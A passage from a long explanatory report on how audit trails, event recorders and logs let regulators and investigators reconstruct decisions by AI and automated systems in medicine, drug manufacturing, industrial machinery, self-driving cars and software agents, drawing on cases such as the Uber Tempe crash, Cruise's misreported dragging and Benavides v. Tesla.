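Unlike that trial, an earlier and larger one tested whether explanations help. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Some then saw advice from a fairly accurate model and some from a biased one, which might, for example, always diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also got explanations, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

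| Advice | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 |
| Accurate model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points that clinicians lost with the biased model, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They helped this little even though the highlighted areas often had nothing to do with the disease, which should have warned clinicians that something was wrong.

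The experiment resembles Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust. The clinicians kept following the biased model often enough to do much worse than they had alone. Both studies used written cases, and clinicians may be more careful with real patients, or less careful when they are busy. But the results are hard to reconcile with the legal assumption that a professional who can see the basis for a recommendation won't rely on it too much.

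They also suggest an inexpensive way to improve the Utah trial. If reviewing doctors see the AI's recommendation before deciding, the recommendation itself may cause some of their agreement. The state could have Doctronic hide the recommendation from a random half of the reviewers until they have recorded their own decisions. If agreement in that half fell from 91% to 80%, the state would have good reason to keep the trial in its first phase.

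## Batch records, machine safety and industrial control in manufacturing

In drug manufacturing, the term "audit trail" has had a precise legal meaning since 1997. It is the history of changes to an electronic record, kept mainly to stop anyone from quietly replacing a bad result with a good one.

### Keeping the old value

A batch record describes how a factory made one batch of a drug, including the ingredients, machine settings and test results. US manufacturers that keep these records electronically must follow an FDA rule known as 21 CFR Part 11. The rule requires "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" of what operators create, modify or delete. A change must not hide the earlier entry. The company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record and let the FDA copy it.

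Europe's counterpart is Annex 11 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice. It is less strict about having an audit trail, since companies need only consider one based on a risk assessment. But they should also document the reason for each change to important data, which the US clause doesn't mention, and review the trail regularly. The 2011 version still applies while regulators revise it, according to the software vendor Scilife.

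An invented entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | Batch 2207, strength of active ingredient |
| Old value | 94.6% |
| New value | 95.3% |
| Who and when | Analyst 12, 9 November 2026, 16:41 |
| Reason | Peak measured again |

If the minimum strength is 95%, this change turned a failed batch into a saleable one. It may have been legitimate, because the analyst may have corrected where the software marked the start of the peak on the instrument's graph. A reviewer who sees both numbers will at least know to ask why the result changed.

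An audit trail can keep bad batches off the market only if someone reads it before they are released. In 2005, FDA investigators found that laboratory staff at Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, had substituted samples, changed recorded weights and reprocessed data until failing batches passed. The laboratory software kept an audit trail, but the company's quality unit hadn't reviewed it before releasing batches. The trail helped the investigators, but by then people had been taking the drugs. Able recalled its entire product line and filed for bankruptcy that year, and in 2007 four former employees pleaded guilty to criminal charges. Buta observes in *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail* that many teams still log who changed what and when, and think that is enough.

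### Which models may judge a medicine

Regulators are now deciding what to require of AI in the same factories. In July 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, released a draft of *Annex 22* for consultation. It covers trained models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, such as one that uses photographs to reject cracked vials.

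Under the draft, such a model should be static, meaning that it stops learning before the factory uses it, and deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. The draft excludes generative AI and large language models from critical work. Companies may use them in less critical work, but a qualified person must make sure that the output is suitable.

These limits make replay much easier. If the factory has kept the photograph and the model version, an inspector can rerun the decision a year later and should get the same answer.

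The draft's rules on explanation apply when the company tests the model. During testing, the system should record which features of the data contributed to each decision, for example with a heat map over the photograph. Someone should review those features before approving the test results. A heat map could show that the model was rejecting vials because of a reflection rather than a crack. The system should also log the model's confidence, and the company should consider having the model answer "undecided" when confidence is very low.

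The draft doesn't require an explanation for each vial once the line is running. This is reasonable if the factory can rerun the model on the original photographs, but a line that fills 300 vials a minute around the clock produces 432,000 photographs a day. The draft calls for companies to keep the test data but doesn't mention keeping production images.

The draft is stronger on when an approval stops being valid. If the model, the process or even the physical objects in front of the camera change, the company should decide whether to test again, and it must justify a decision not to. Vials made of slightly different glass would count as a change. The model must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company first has to find out how often its human inspectors are wrong.

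In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a case that shows why the conditions of use matter so much. A drug company used an AI tool to rate the risk of manufacturing incidents, and the company's quality team approved each rating. Months later, a review by site found that no incident at one packaging site had been rated above medium, although some should have been rated high-risk. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, and it gave a low score when it didn't find words such as "sterile".

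An audit trail of that tool would have shown a plausible rating and a human approval every time, and the error was visible only in the pattern across entries. Regular review of single entries would have caught the fraud at Able but would probably have missed this error. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, after about 1,300 comments, and the European Medicines Agency had said it expected a final text by the end of the year. The ban on language models may not remain in that text. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency is reassessing the ban and held a workshop in the summer on possible safeguards. If the final text allows models that can answer the same question differently each time, rerunning them will no longer reliably reproduce a decision. Factories would then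 have to store far more information when the model makes a decision.

### Logs that a machine must keep

A robot arm can injure someone nearby immediately, whereas a bad batch usually has to get past several checks before it reaches a patient. From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will require machines to be designed to keep certain records.

| What the machine must be able to record | Minimum period |
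|---|---|
| Evidence of any intervention in its software, or change to its software or settings, legitimate or not | None stated |
| Data about interventions, and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale | Five years after the upload |
| Data on how software-based safety systems reached safety decisions, if the machine has "self-evolving behaviour" and some autonomy | One year after collection |

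The five-year period starts when someone uploads the software. If a factory installs a safety update in March 2027 and is still running it in April 2032, the log may already be gone. Another clause partly makes up for this by requiring the machine to identify its installed safety software at any time. An investigator could therefore find out which version was running, but perhaps not when it was installed.

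The five-year and one-year logs exist "exclusively" to show a national authority, after a reasoned request, that the machine meets the regulation. These clauses give an injured worker no right to see the logs, though a court might order their release under other law. If the worker sues after 14 months, the record of the safety decision may no longer exist.

Unlike draft Annex 22, the regulation allows machines that keep learning, within limits. The manufacturer sets the bounds of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules where this could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning, and the machine must stay within its defined task and space. Where relevant, it must also tell operators in a comprehensible way what it is about to do and why. Unusually for an explanation, this comes before the action, while operators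 can still step back.

Until July 2026, an AI safety component in a machine was due to fall fully under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. The European Union then moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. The European Commission must instead write the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the Machinery Regulation, through rules that apply by 2 August 2028. Those rules must reflect the Act's logging requirement and the provider's duty to keep logs.

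EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace safety, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the aim is to reorganise these duties without removing them, but that the result depends on what the Commission writes. Trade unions expect a worse result, and the federation industriAll Europe calls the move deregulation. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* attributes the move to lobbying by parts of the machinery industry.

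The unions may be too pessimistic about manufacturers' logs, since the Commission has to carry those duties over. But the articles that the Commission must reflect don't include Article 26, which requires an organisation using a high-risk system to keep the system's logs. Unless the Commission adds a similar duty, a factory could delete the logs on its own servers without breaking either law.

### Why factory control is different

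Factories rely on operational technology, meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives voluntary guidance on adding AI to these systems. It comes from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. Several of its warnings are relevant to what an audit trail can contain.

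An AI system that has to request permission for each adjustment may be too slow to control a machine. A programmable logic controller, the small industrial computer that runs a machine, reads the sensors and adjusts the motors, often every few milliseconds. If a remote policy engine takes half a second to process a request, a conveyor moving at one metre per second travels half a metre in that time. The factory therefore can't request permission before each adjustment, the way the housing agency does before each pause. Instead, it has to approve a range of speeds in advance and let the controller enforce it. One approval may then cover thousands of adjustments that nobody reviewed individually.

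A controller that reads 100 signals every 10 milliseconds produces 864 million values a day, so engineers usually store only changes, alarms and samples. Much industrial control equipment is old. CISA notes that it often lacks standard data formats and computing power, and some of it keeps no event log.

The agencies also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used" to make safety decisions. Their reason is that the models are unreliable and can produce plausible but false output. That reason may weaken as models improve. A more lasting one is that a separate safety controller doesn't share the AI's faults, so it can still stop the machine when the AI is wrong. Its rules are also short enough for an investigator to read.

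Where AI does influence control, the guidance recommends points at which a person can intervene, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. If the AI fails, the process should fall back to ordinary automation or manual control. Logs should identify the AI separately from any person or ordinary machine, which would prevent the confusion caused by borrowed logins.

The guidance gives less detail on how to do this in the hardest cases. Its example of an audit trail, with timestamps, inputs and outputs, is for a system that only reads data and recommends maintenance. The agencies concede that a robust trail of AI decisions may be difficult to produce, and that it is an open question whether current tools for explaining models are adequate for such settings.

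### A line speeds up and stops

Suppose a packaging line has an AI optimiser that adjusts the conveyor's speed. On 3 February, the production manager signs a change request that lets the optimiser choose any speed from 0.60 to 0.95 metres per second. A separate safety controller cuts the motor's power if the belt exceeds 1.00 metres per second.

At 14:02:10, the optimiser raises the belt speed from 0.80 to 0.94. The belt is nearly empty, so it overshoots. At 14:02:13, the safety controller measures 1.01 and stops the line.

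| Question | Record that answers it |
|---|---|
| Who allowed the AI to change the speed? | The change request, with the manager's signature and the range |
| What made this change, and was it within the range? | The line controller's log: optimiser, 0.80 to 0.94, accepted |
| What information did the AI have? | The optimiser's log of its inputs, such as a queue of 300 cartons |
| Why did the line stop? | The safety controller's event record: measured 1.01, limit 1.00 |
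| Why was the limit 1.00? | The manufacturer's risk assessment |
| Who restarted the line? | The log of the operator's control panel |

The records of what the AI was allowed to do and the record of the stop are in different systems, and an investigator needs both. An investigator with only the line controller's log would see a speed increase and then a stop three seconds later, and might wrongly conclude that the AI had exceeded its permitted speed range. The safety controller's record gives the reason for the stop but doesn't show that an AI had chosen the speed.

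After reading these records together, the investigator should return to the change request and check whether anyone tested how much an empty belt's speed overshoots, because the manager left a margin of only 0.05 metres per second below the safety limit. If no such test is attached, the manager had the authority to approve the range but little evidence that it was suitable.

Matching the two records depends on the clocks. If the safety controller's clock is five seconds slow, it will record the stop at 14:02:08, two seconds before the AI raised the speed, and the investigator may wrongly rule the AI out. Factories can prevent this by synchronising their clocks, or at least recording how far apart they are.

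The Machinery Regulation would not guarantee all of these records, even for a new line. It doesn't define "intervention", and a speed change within an approved range probably isn't one. The machine would have to record a widening of that range, because it changes the settings. The one-year record of safety decisions is compulsory only if the machine counts as self-evolving, which might depend on whether the optimiser is part of the machine's own control system or the factory added it later.

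On an older line, a simple safety relay might do the safety controller's job. It would cut the power just as reliably but record nothing. The line controller's log would then contain only "safety circuit open", which could mean that the belt ran too fast, someone opened a guard or a worker pressed the emergency stop.

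## Reconstructing who was in control in vehicles and robots

After the packaging line stopped, an investigator had to match records from two systems to find out what happened. A car that can drive itself may also carry two recorders. One records how the car moved in a crash, and the other whether a person or the software was driving.

### Two recorders

An event data recorder (EDR) saves a few seconds of data around a crash, such as the car's speed and whether the brakes were on. It was designed for cars with human drivers, so it didn't need to show who or what had applied the brakes. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) adds that information. Chen and Hynd's summary of their work for the UK transport department, *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (2025), compares a DSSAD to an aircraft's black box.

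| | EDR | DSSAD |
|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | How did the car move just before and during the crash? | Was the software driving, and had it asked a person to take over? |
| When it saves data | Usually when a crash is severe enough to deploy the air bags | When control changes or the system fails, with more detail around events such as collisions |
| Invented entry | 58 mph, brake off | 08:14:20, takeover requested |

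Suppose a car hits a van seven seconds after its software alerted the driver to take over. The event data recorder (EDR) would show that the brakes weren't applied. The Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) would show that the software was still driving and had issued the alert, but not whether seven seconds was long enough for the driver to respond.

Chen and Hynd also point out that hitting a pedestrian or cyclist may not trigger an EDR. A person weighs so much less than a car that the car barely slows down.

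### What the rules require

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), every vehicle they cover must have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), and manufacturers must keep monitoring how their vehicles perform after sale. The first of the two texts is a UN Regulation for places such as Britain and the EU, where authorities approve vehicles before sale. The second is a global technical regulation that countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, can also use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the second text relies on a safety case instead of a single pass mark.

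The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives governments six months to object to the draft rules, provisionally numbered Regulation 185. The UN received the draft on 28 July, so it can't count as adopted before late January 2027. UN News expected the rules to take effect sooner, within about a month.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that summarises UN vehicle documents, a DSSAD must log when someone switches automated driving on or off, when the car leaves the conditions it was designed for, and when it falls back to a safer state. It must also save images from seven seconds before a collision to seven seconds after. The working group is still discussing whether near misses should trigger a recording.

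The same group is revising the EDR rules, with a text due in March 2027. It chose ten readings a second rather than two, despite manufacturers' objections about the burden. At 62 mph, a car travels about 14 metres between readings at two a second and under 3 metres at ten. The higher rate could let an investigator tell whether the driver braked before or after a junction.

US federal law doesn't require an EDR, but it specifies what one must record if a manufacturer installs it, as nearly all do. A December 2024 rule lengthens the record of the car's movements before a crash from 5 seconds to 20, at ten readings a second. As issued, it applies to most new cars from September 2027. The federal government has relied on crash reports from companies to monitor automated driving, and has not required a DSSAD. Because it supported the global technical regulation, it must consider those rules for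 US law, but it doesn't have to adopt them. California has gone further by requiring companies that deploy automated cars there to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision.

In Britain, a DSSAD entry could determine who is legally responsible. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how a car drives itself. Chen and Hynd write that if the record confirms the automated system was in control, this company would be liable instead of the person on board. The Act also creates inspectors who will investigate incidents without assigning blame. The government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027, and much of the detail depends on secondary legislation.

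### Tempe, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, set out the evidence in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

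The middle column below comes from the car's log. The right-hand column comes from Uber's explanation of how it had designed the system.

| Seconds before impact | What the log showed | What the design explained |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 | Laser sensor classifies her as "other", not moving | The system treated unknown objects as stationary |
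| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between vehicle and "other" | Each change made the system disregard where she had been |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not moving; then, at 2.5, travelling along the next lane | The system assumed that a bicycle in a lane would follow it |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's path; the car plans to steer around her | |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; braking held back | A one-second delay, to avoid braking hard at false alarms |
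| 0.2 | Alarm sounds; the car plans to slow gradually | The system braked hard only if that could prevent the crash |
| 0.02 | Operator takes the wheel, switching off automated driving | |

The log alone shows that the system tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds without predicting that she would cross in front of the car, but it doesn't show why. The sensors had not failed. Each time the system reclassified her, it discarded her track and had to start a new one. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

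The last row shows that asking only who was in control at impact can be misleading. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, so strictly speaking a person was driving, but the car moved only about 35 centimetres in that time. The software had been driving for the previous 19 minutes and first sounded an alarm about Herzberg 0.2 seconds before impact.

Other records showed what the operator was doing. An inward-facing camera recorded her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console 23 times in the last three minutes, and she was looking there for about five of the last six seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that controlled Uber's system, but the tablet's log showed no interaction. Records from a streaming service showed that her phone had been playing a television show throughout the trip. This evidence was harder to dispute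 because no single company held all of it.

Uber supplied the data from its automated system. Investigators checked its record of the car's movements against separate recorders that Volvo had built into the car, and the two matched. Volvo's recorders couldn't confirm how Uber's software had classified Herzberg, so the NTSB depended on Uber for that information.

Some of the most important facts were in none of the car's logs:

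- Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other.
- About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.
- Supervisors told investigators that they rarely watched the videos from the inward-facing cameras.
- Uber's self-driving division had no safety manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

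Investigators learned these facts from company documents, engineers and interviews. They had no approval file because Arizona hadn't required Uber to apply for permission to test. State bodies told investigators that they had not sought any safety information from developers, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

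Uber cooperated with its investigators, but in October 2023 regulators in San Francisco had to deal with a company that gave an inaccurate account of its accurate records.

A car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Its software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, after which it is sensible to pull over.

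Cruise had video of the dragging but didn't mention the dragging in its written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, according to Legal Newsline's *Cruise agrees to 500k fine for false report influencing federal probe*. Staff tried to show officials the video in a meeting, but technical problems interfered. A law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct later found that staff had meant to rely on the video to inform officials and hadn't told them about the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles complained that it had seen the video only up to the initial stop, which Cruise disputed.

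NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million. In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving the agency a false record to influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). It paid a further $500,000 under a three-year agreement that lets it avoid prosecution if it keeps to the terms.

The regulators relied on Cruise to tell them what the video showed. They could have avoided this by requiring the company to hand over the full recording after any injury and having their own staff watch it. A hash chain would not have helped, because nobody altered the video.

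### Tesla and the missing file

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, people seeking the crash data were told that it couldn't be found. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that required him to watch the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

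The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the car had sent Tesla a package of crash data within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it didn't have the data. They then hired an expert, known online as greentheonly, who recovered traces of the package from the car's computer and showed that the car had uploaded it. Tesla then found the file on its servers. Its lawyers said that the company had been clumsy and had not hidden anything.

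The evidence showed that Autopilot was steering while McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of the speed. Because both were controlling the car, a recorder that could store only "driver" or "software" would have been wrong.

On 1 August 2025 a Miami jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to McGee and one-third to Tesla. It awarded $243 million against the company, including $200 million in punitive damages. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, and Tesla appealed. In July business groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. The brief announced on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) page argues that the verdict would require manufacturers to adopt non-standard safety features and that the punitive damages are excessive. The appeal was still pending in August.

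The new UN rules address part of this problem. Under the guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, anyone entitled to DSSAD data should be able to retrieve it through an interface that follows a public standard, wherever the company stores it. With such an interface, the plaintiffs might not have needed a hacker. But the guidance covers automated driving, not driver assistance such as Autopilot. A standard interface also doesn't settle who is entitled to the data, so crash victims may still need a court order.

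### How a driverless permit grows and shrinks

California, unlike Arizona in 2018, grants permission for self-driving cars in stages. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs a permit from the state's Public Utilities Commission. To operate in new areas, at higher speeds or in worse weather, it must apply again with evidence that its cars can handle those conditions.

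Regulators expanded and then suspended Cruise's driverless service within three months. In August 2023 the commission let Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and the Department of Motor Vehicles had Cruise halve its fleet. On 24 October, three weeks after the dragging, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

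A regulator that depends on a company's own records for such decisions may act late or not at all, so records from outsiders are particularly useful. School buses in Austin, Texas, have cameras that film drivers who illegally pass while children are getting on or off. In autumn 2025 the school district used the footage to document 19 illegal passes by driverless cars run by Waymo, a sister company of Google. Some happened after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them. NHTSA was already investigating, and in December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars to correct the software. The district continued to report illegal passes, and in January 2026 the NTSB opened its own investigation.

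None of the 19 cases was a crash, so an EDR would have saved no data on them. Waymo's cars presumably recorded them all, but nobody outside the company could have used those records to count them. Since July 2026, California has had another source of outside evidence. Police can issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles.

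### A black box for robots

Robots have no general equivalent of these recorders. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry one. It would continuously record the robot's sensor data, internal state and decisions, so that investigators could work out, for example, why a care robot failed to call for help when someone fell.

The idea has led to more research and standards than installed recorders. Winfield, Jirotka and their colleagues published a draft open standard in 2022 for social robots (robots designed to interact with people). They also staged mock accidents to find out what investigators would need. A 2021 standard from IEEE, the engineering association, includes recorders among its measures for making autonomous systems transparent, but it is voluntary. The closest legal requirement may be the EU Machinery Regulation's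 log of safety decisions, which applies only to some machines.

US rules require most drones to broadcast an identity, their position and the location of the pilot or take-off point. Police can use the broadcast to find the pilot, but it doesn't show whether the pilot or the software chose a particular turn. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) recommends that agents in vehicles, robots and drones have tamper-evident logs, versioned policies and a clear way for people to override them. The survey finds that inadequate human oversight is a recurring gap in these fields.

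### Does the record just blame the human?

Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little real control. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, except that the operator protects the technology and the company behind it. Better records could make this worse, because it is much easier to film an operator than to record the decisions that put the operator in that position.

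The Tempe crash strongly supports this objection. Uber's inward-facing camera recorded the operator's every glance, but no device recorded the discussion in which managers decided that one operator was enough. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the operator the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors.

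Regular review of the camera's video could have protected Herzberg. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's video reviews caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation for rare failures, and that they get worse as the automation gets more reliable. If an employer knows this but doesn't review the video it keeps, the video will mostly be used after something has gone wrong.

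But the blame had some basis, because the NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react in time to prevent the crash. The same records also exposed faults that had nothing to do with her. Without the log of changing classifications, investigators might never have asked why the software kept losing track of Herzberg, and the one-second delay would have been hard to discover from outside. Uber then changed the software to remember where an object had been, removed the delay, left Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second operator back in each car. The records in *Benavides* helped shift some of the blame from the driver to the manufacturer.

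Both the objection and the reply are right about Tempe, because different institutions used the evidence for different purposes. A prosecutor has to decide whether a particular person committed a crime, and video of someone looking at a phone is easy for a jury to understand. The NTSB was trying to prevent the next crash, so it asked for design documents and interviewed managers. By law, its reports can't be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. This helps keep its investigations from becoming trials, but it means Herzberg's family couldn't have relied in court on the fullest public account of Uber's design faults.

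Companies could make the evidence less one-sided by recording their own decisions as carefully as they record what their operators do. If Uber had kept a signed record of its decision to use a single operator, including how often supervisors would check the video, investigators could have compared that plan with what supervisors did. Whoever signed the record would then have had to answer for the unwatched videos, just as the operator had to answer for watching television.

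## Why a log alone cannot establish a cause

In the Tempe crash, the car's log showed that the software kept reclassifying Herzberg, but investigators needed Uber's account of the design to understand why that mattered. Engineers could explain the software's rules because they had written them. Nobody writes down the rules by which a language model chooses its next action, and several quite different rules may fit the record of its past actions.

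### Two rules that leave the same log

Suppose a tenants' group complains that the housing agent singles out people with foreign names. An auditor checks a month of records and finds that every tenant whose payment the agent paused had both a foreign name and a changed address in the register, while the other tenants had neither. Real data would be less tidy, but the two facts could easily occur together, since people who have recently arrived in a country often move house.

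A rule based on the address, a rule based on the name, or either of two combinations of them would have produced this log.

| Tenant | In the log? | Address rule | Name rule | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed address, foreign name | Yes | Pause | Pause | Pause | Pause |
| Same address, familiar name | Yes | Pay | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Changed address, familiar name | No | Pause | Pay | Pay | Pause |
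| Same address, foreign name | No | Pay | Pause | Pay | Pause |

The board approved the address rule. Under the other three, a tenant's name affects whether the rent arrives, which would probably be unlawful discrimination. The auditor can't tell from the log which rule the system used, because the four rules give different results only for tenants who aren't in it.

The auditor can tell the rules apart by changing one fact at a time. In a test system, the auditor takes a claim that the agent paused, replaces the name with a familiar one and runs the agent again. If the agent still pauses the payment, only the address rule and the "either" rule remain. The auditor then restores the original name, makes the addresses match and runs the agent once more. If the agent pays, only the address rule is left of the four. The agent might instead follow a more complicated rule, so the auditor should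 repeat the test on many claims.

The auditor could have a complete, accurate log and still not know what the agent would have done with a claim it never received. A gap in the log is a different problem, because the missing entry would describe something that happened, and another system may have recorded it.

A longer log sometimes helps. If a tenant called Smith moves house next month and the agent pauses the payment, that is evidence against the name rule. But Smith's claim will differ from the others in more than the name. If it is unusually large, for example, the auditor would have to consider whether the amount affected the decision.

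### When a rerun settles it

Anyone with the stored rule and inputs can, however, recalculate the policy engine's decision to grant the same pause. The tenant's name was not an input, so it can't have affected that decision. The agency can therefore explain why its software allowed the request, but not why the agent made it.

An agency can also rerun a language model, but it may get a different answer even if it changes nothing. Models usually pick each word partly at random. Even with this randomness turned off, a change in hardware or in how a server groups requests can cause tiny numerical differences that change which word the model picks (*AgentReplay*, 2026). Suppliers also update the models they host. *NovaFabric* (2026) warns that rerunning a prompt next month "is a new experiment". *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) adds that an agent's tools read data that keeps changing.

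Exact repetition is possible under controlled conditions. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites one study in which fixed settings reproduced more than 98% of a model's output, and another that reproduced all of it on fixed hardware. An agency that runs its own model on its own servers therefore has a better chance of reproducing a run than one that rents access. But even a 2% difference could affect what an agent does, since one changed word early in a run can lead it to use a different tool.

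Some products offer a "replay" that doesn't run the model again. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that looks up the model's original answer instead. This reliably reconstructs what happened, and Chawla and Koul use a similar method to test whether new code around the model would have prevented an old failure. But an auditor can't use it to find out whether the model would have answered differently if the same claim had carried a different name, because no answer to that version is stored.

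*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) ranks records by what an auditor can do with them. Records at one level let the auditor put the agent's steps in order, which most monitoring tools already allow. Records at the next level let the auditor rerun a chosen step with a different action while keeping the random choices in the rest of the run the same. The EU's AI Act doesn't require the records needed for such a rerun, so an agency could comply fully and still be unable to find out why its agent paused a payment.

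### Labels on finished traces

To explain an agent's failure, a person or a language model usually reads the finished trace and labels what looks like the mistake. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for instance, sorts 3,211 failed traces into 26 detailed kinds of failure. Such lists are useful for deciding what to look into first, but treating a label as the cause is a mistake.

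In *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a language model checked traces against six criteria, with the outcomes of the runs hidden. On a set of airline customer-service tasks, it found that the agent had lost track of the situation in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Losing track may cause failure, or hard tasks may cause both.

Another of their results shows the danger of reading such figures causally. The model flagged incorrect tool use in 45% of successful airline runs but only 32% of failed ones, yet the errors are unlikely to have caused the success. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that the agent could recover from these errors because they were minor, and that it perhaps made them while attempting something more complex. They acknowledge that their method mainly supports correlational conclusions, that the model's labels are partly subjective,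 that the traces have to be complete, and that broad criteria can hide the details of a decision.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested whether the step labelled as the first mistake in a failed run is where the agent lost the task. Four language models each read 47 failed runs of a coding agent and labelled the first mistake, although in 26 of the 188 answers they reported no mistake. The researchers restarted the agent from many points along each run and counted how often it went on to succeed. If a labelled step had really lost the task, the chance of success should fall at that step.

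For 66% of the labels, the chance of success didn't fall. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step with the largest fall. The two newest models also flagged mistakes in eight of ten successful runs. A human reader flagged only one of those runs, but the chance of success also didn't fall at five of the ten steps tested from that reader's labels.

The models tended to mark the step where a wrong idea became visible, such as a faulty edit or a full statement of the wrong diagnosis. The agent had often adopted the idea earlier, during a routine step such as reading a file. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell over several steps, so there was no single good answer to which step caused the failure.

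These results come from one kind of task, and Shen and colleagues had to leave out about a quarter of the runs because they couldn't reconstruct them exactly. A second, weaker agent from the same model family gave similar results. Despite the limitations, the results are a strong reason not to present a label from a trace as a finding of cause in an audit report.

### Restoring the agent and changing its history

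Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, want researchers to stop making causal claims from labels alone. Their position paper, published in November, concerns claims that an agent failed because of something earlier in its run. To support such a claim, they argue, a researcher should normally:

1. restore the agent and its surroundings to a saved point in the run;
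2. measure whether the restored copy behaves as the original did;
3. change only the part of the history that the explanation blames;
4. continue with both versions of the history and compare the results.

Suppose someone claims that the housing agent paused a payment because it had wrongly noted that the tenant was unreachable. To test this, the tester would correct the note and let the agent continue. Other tests keep the words the same but attribute them to a different source, replace the history with harmless text of the same length, or insert an error into a run that had none.

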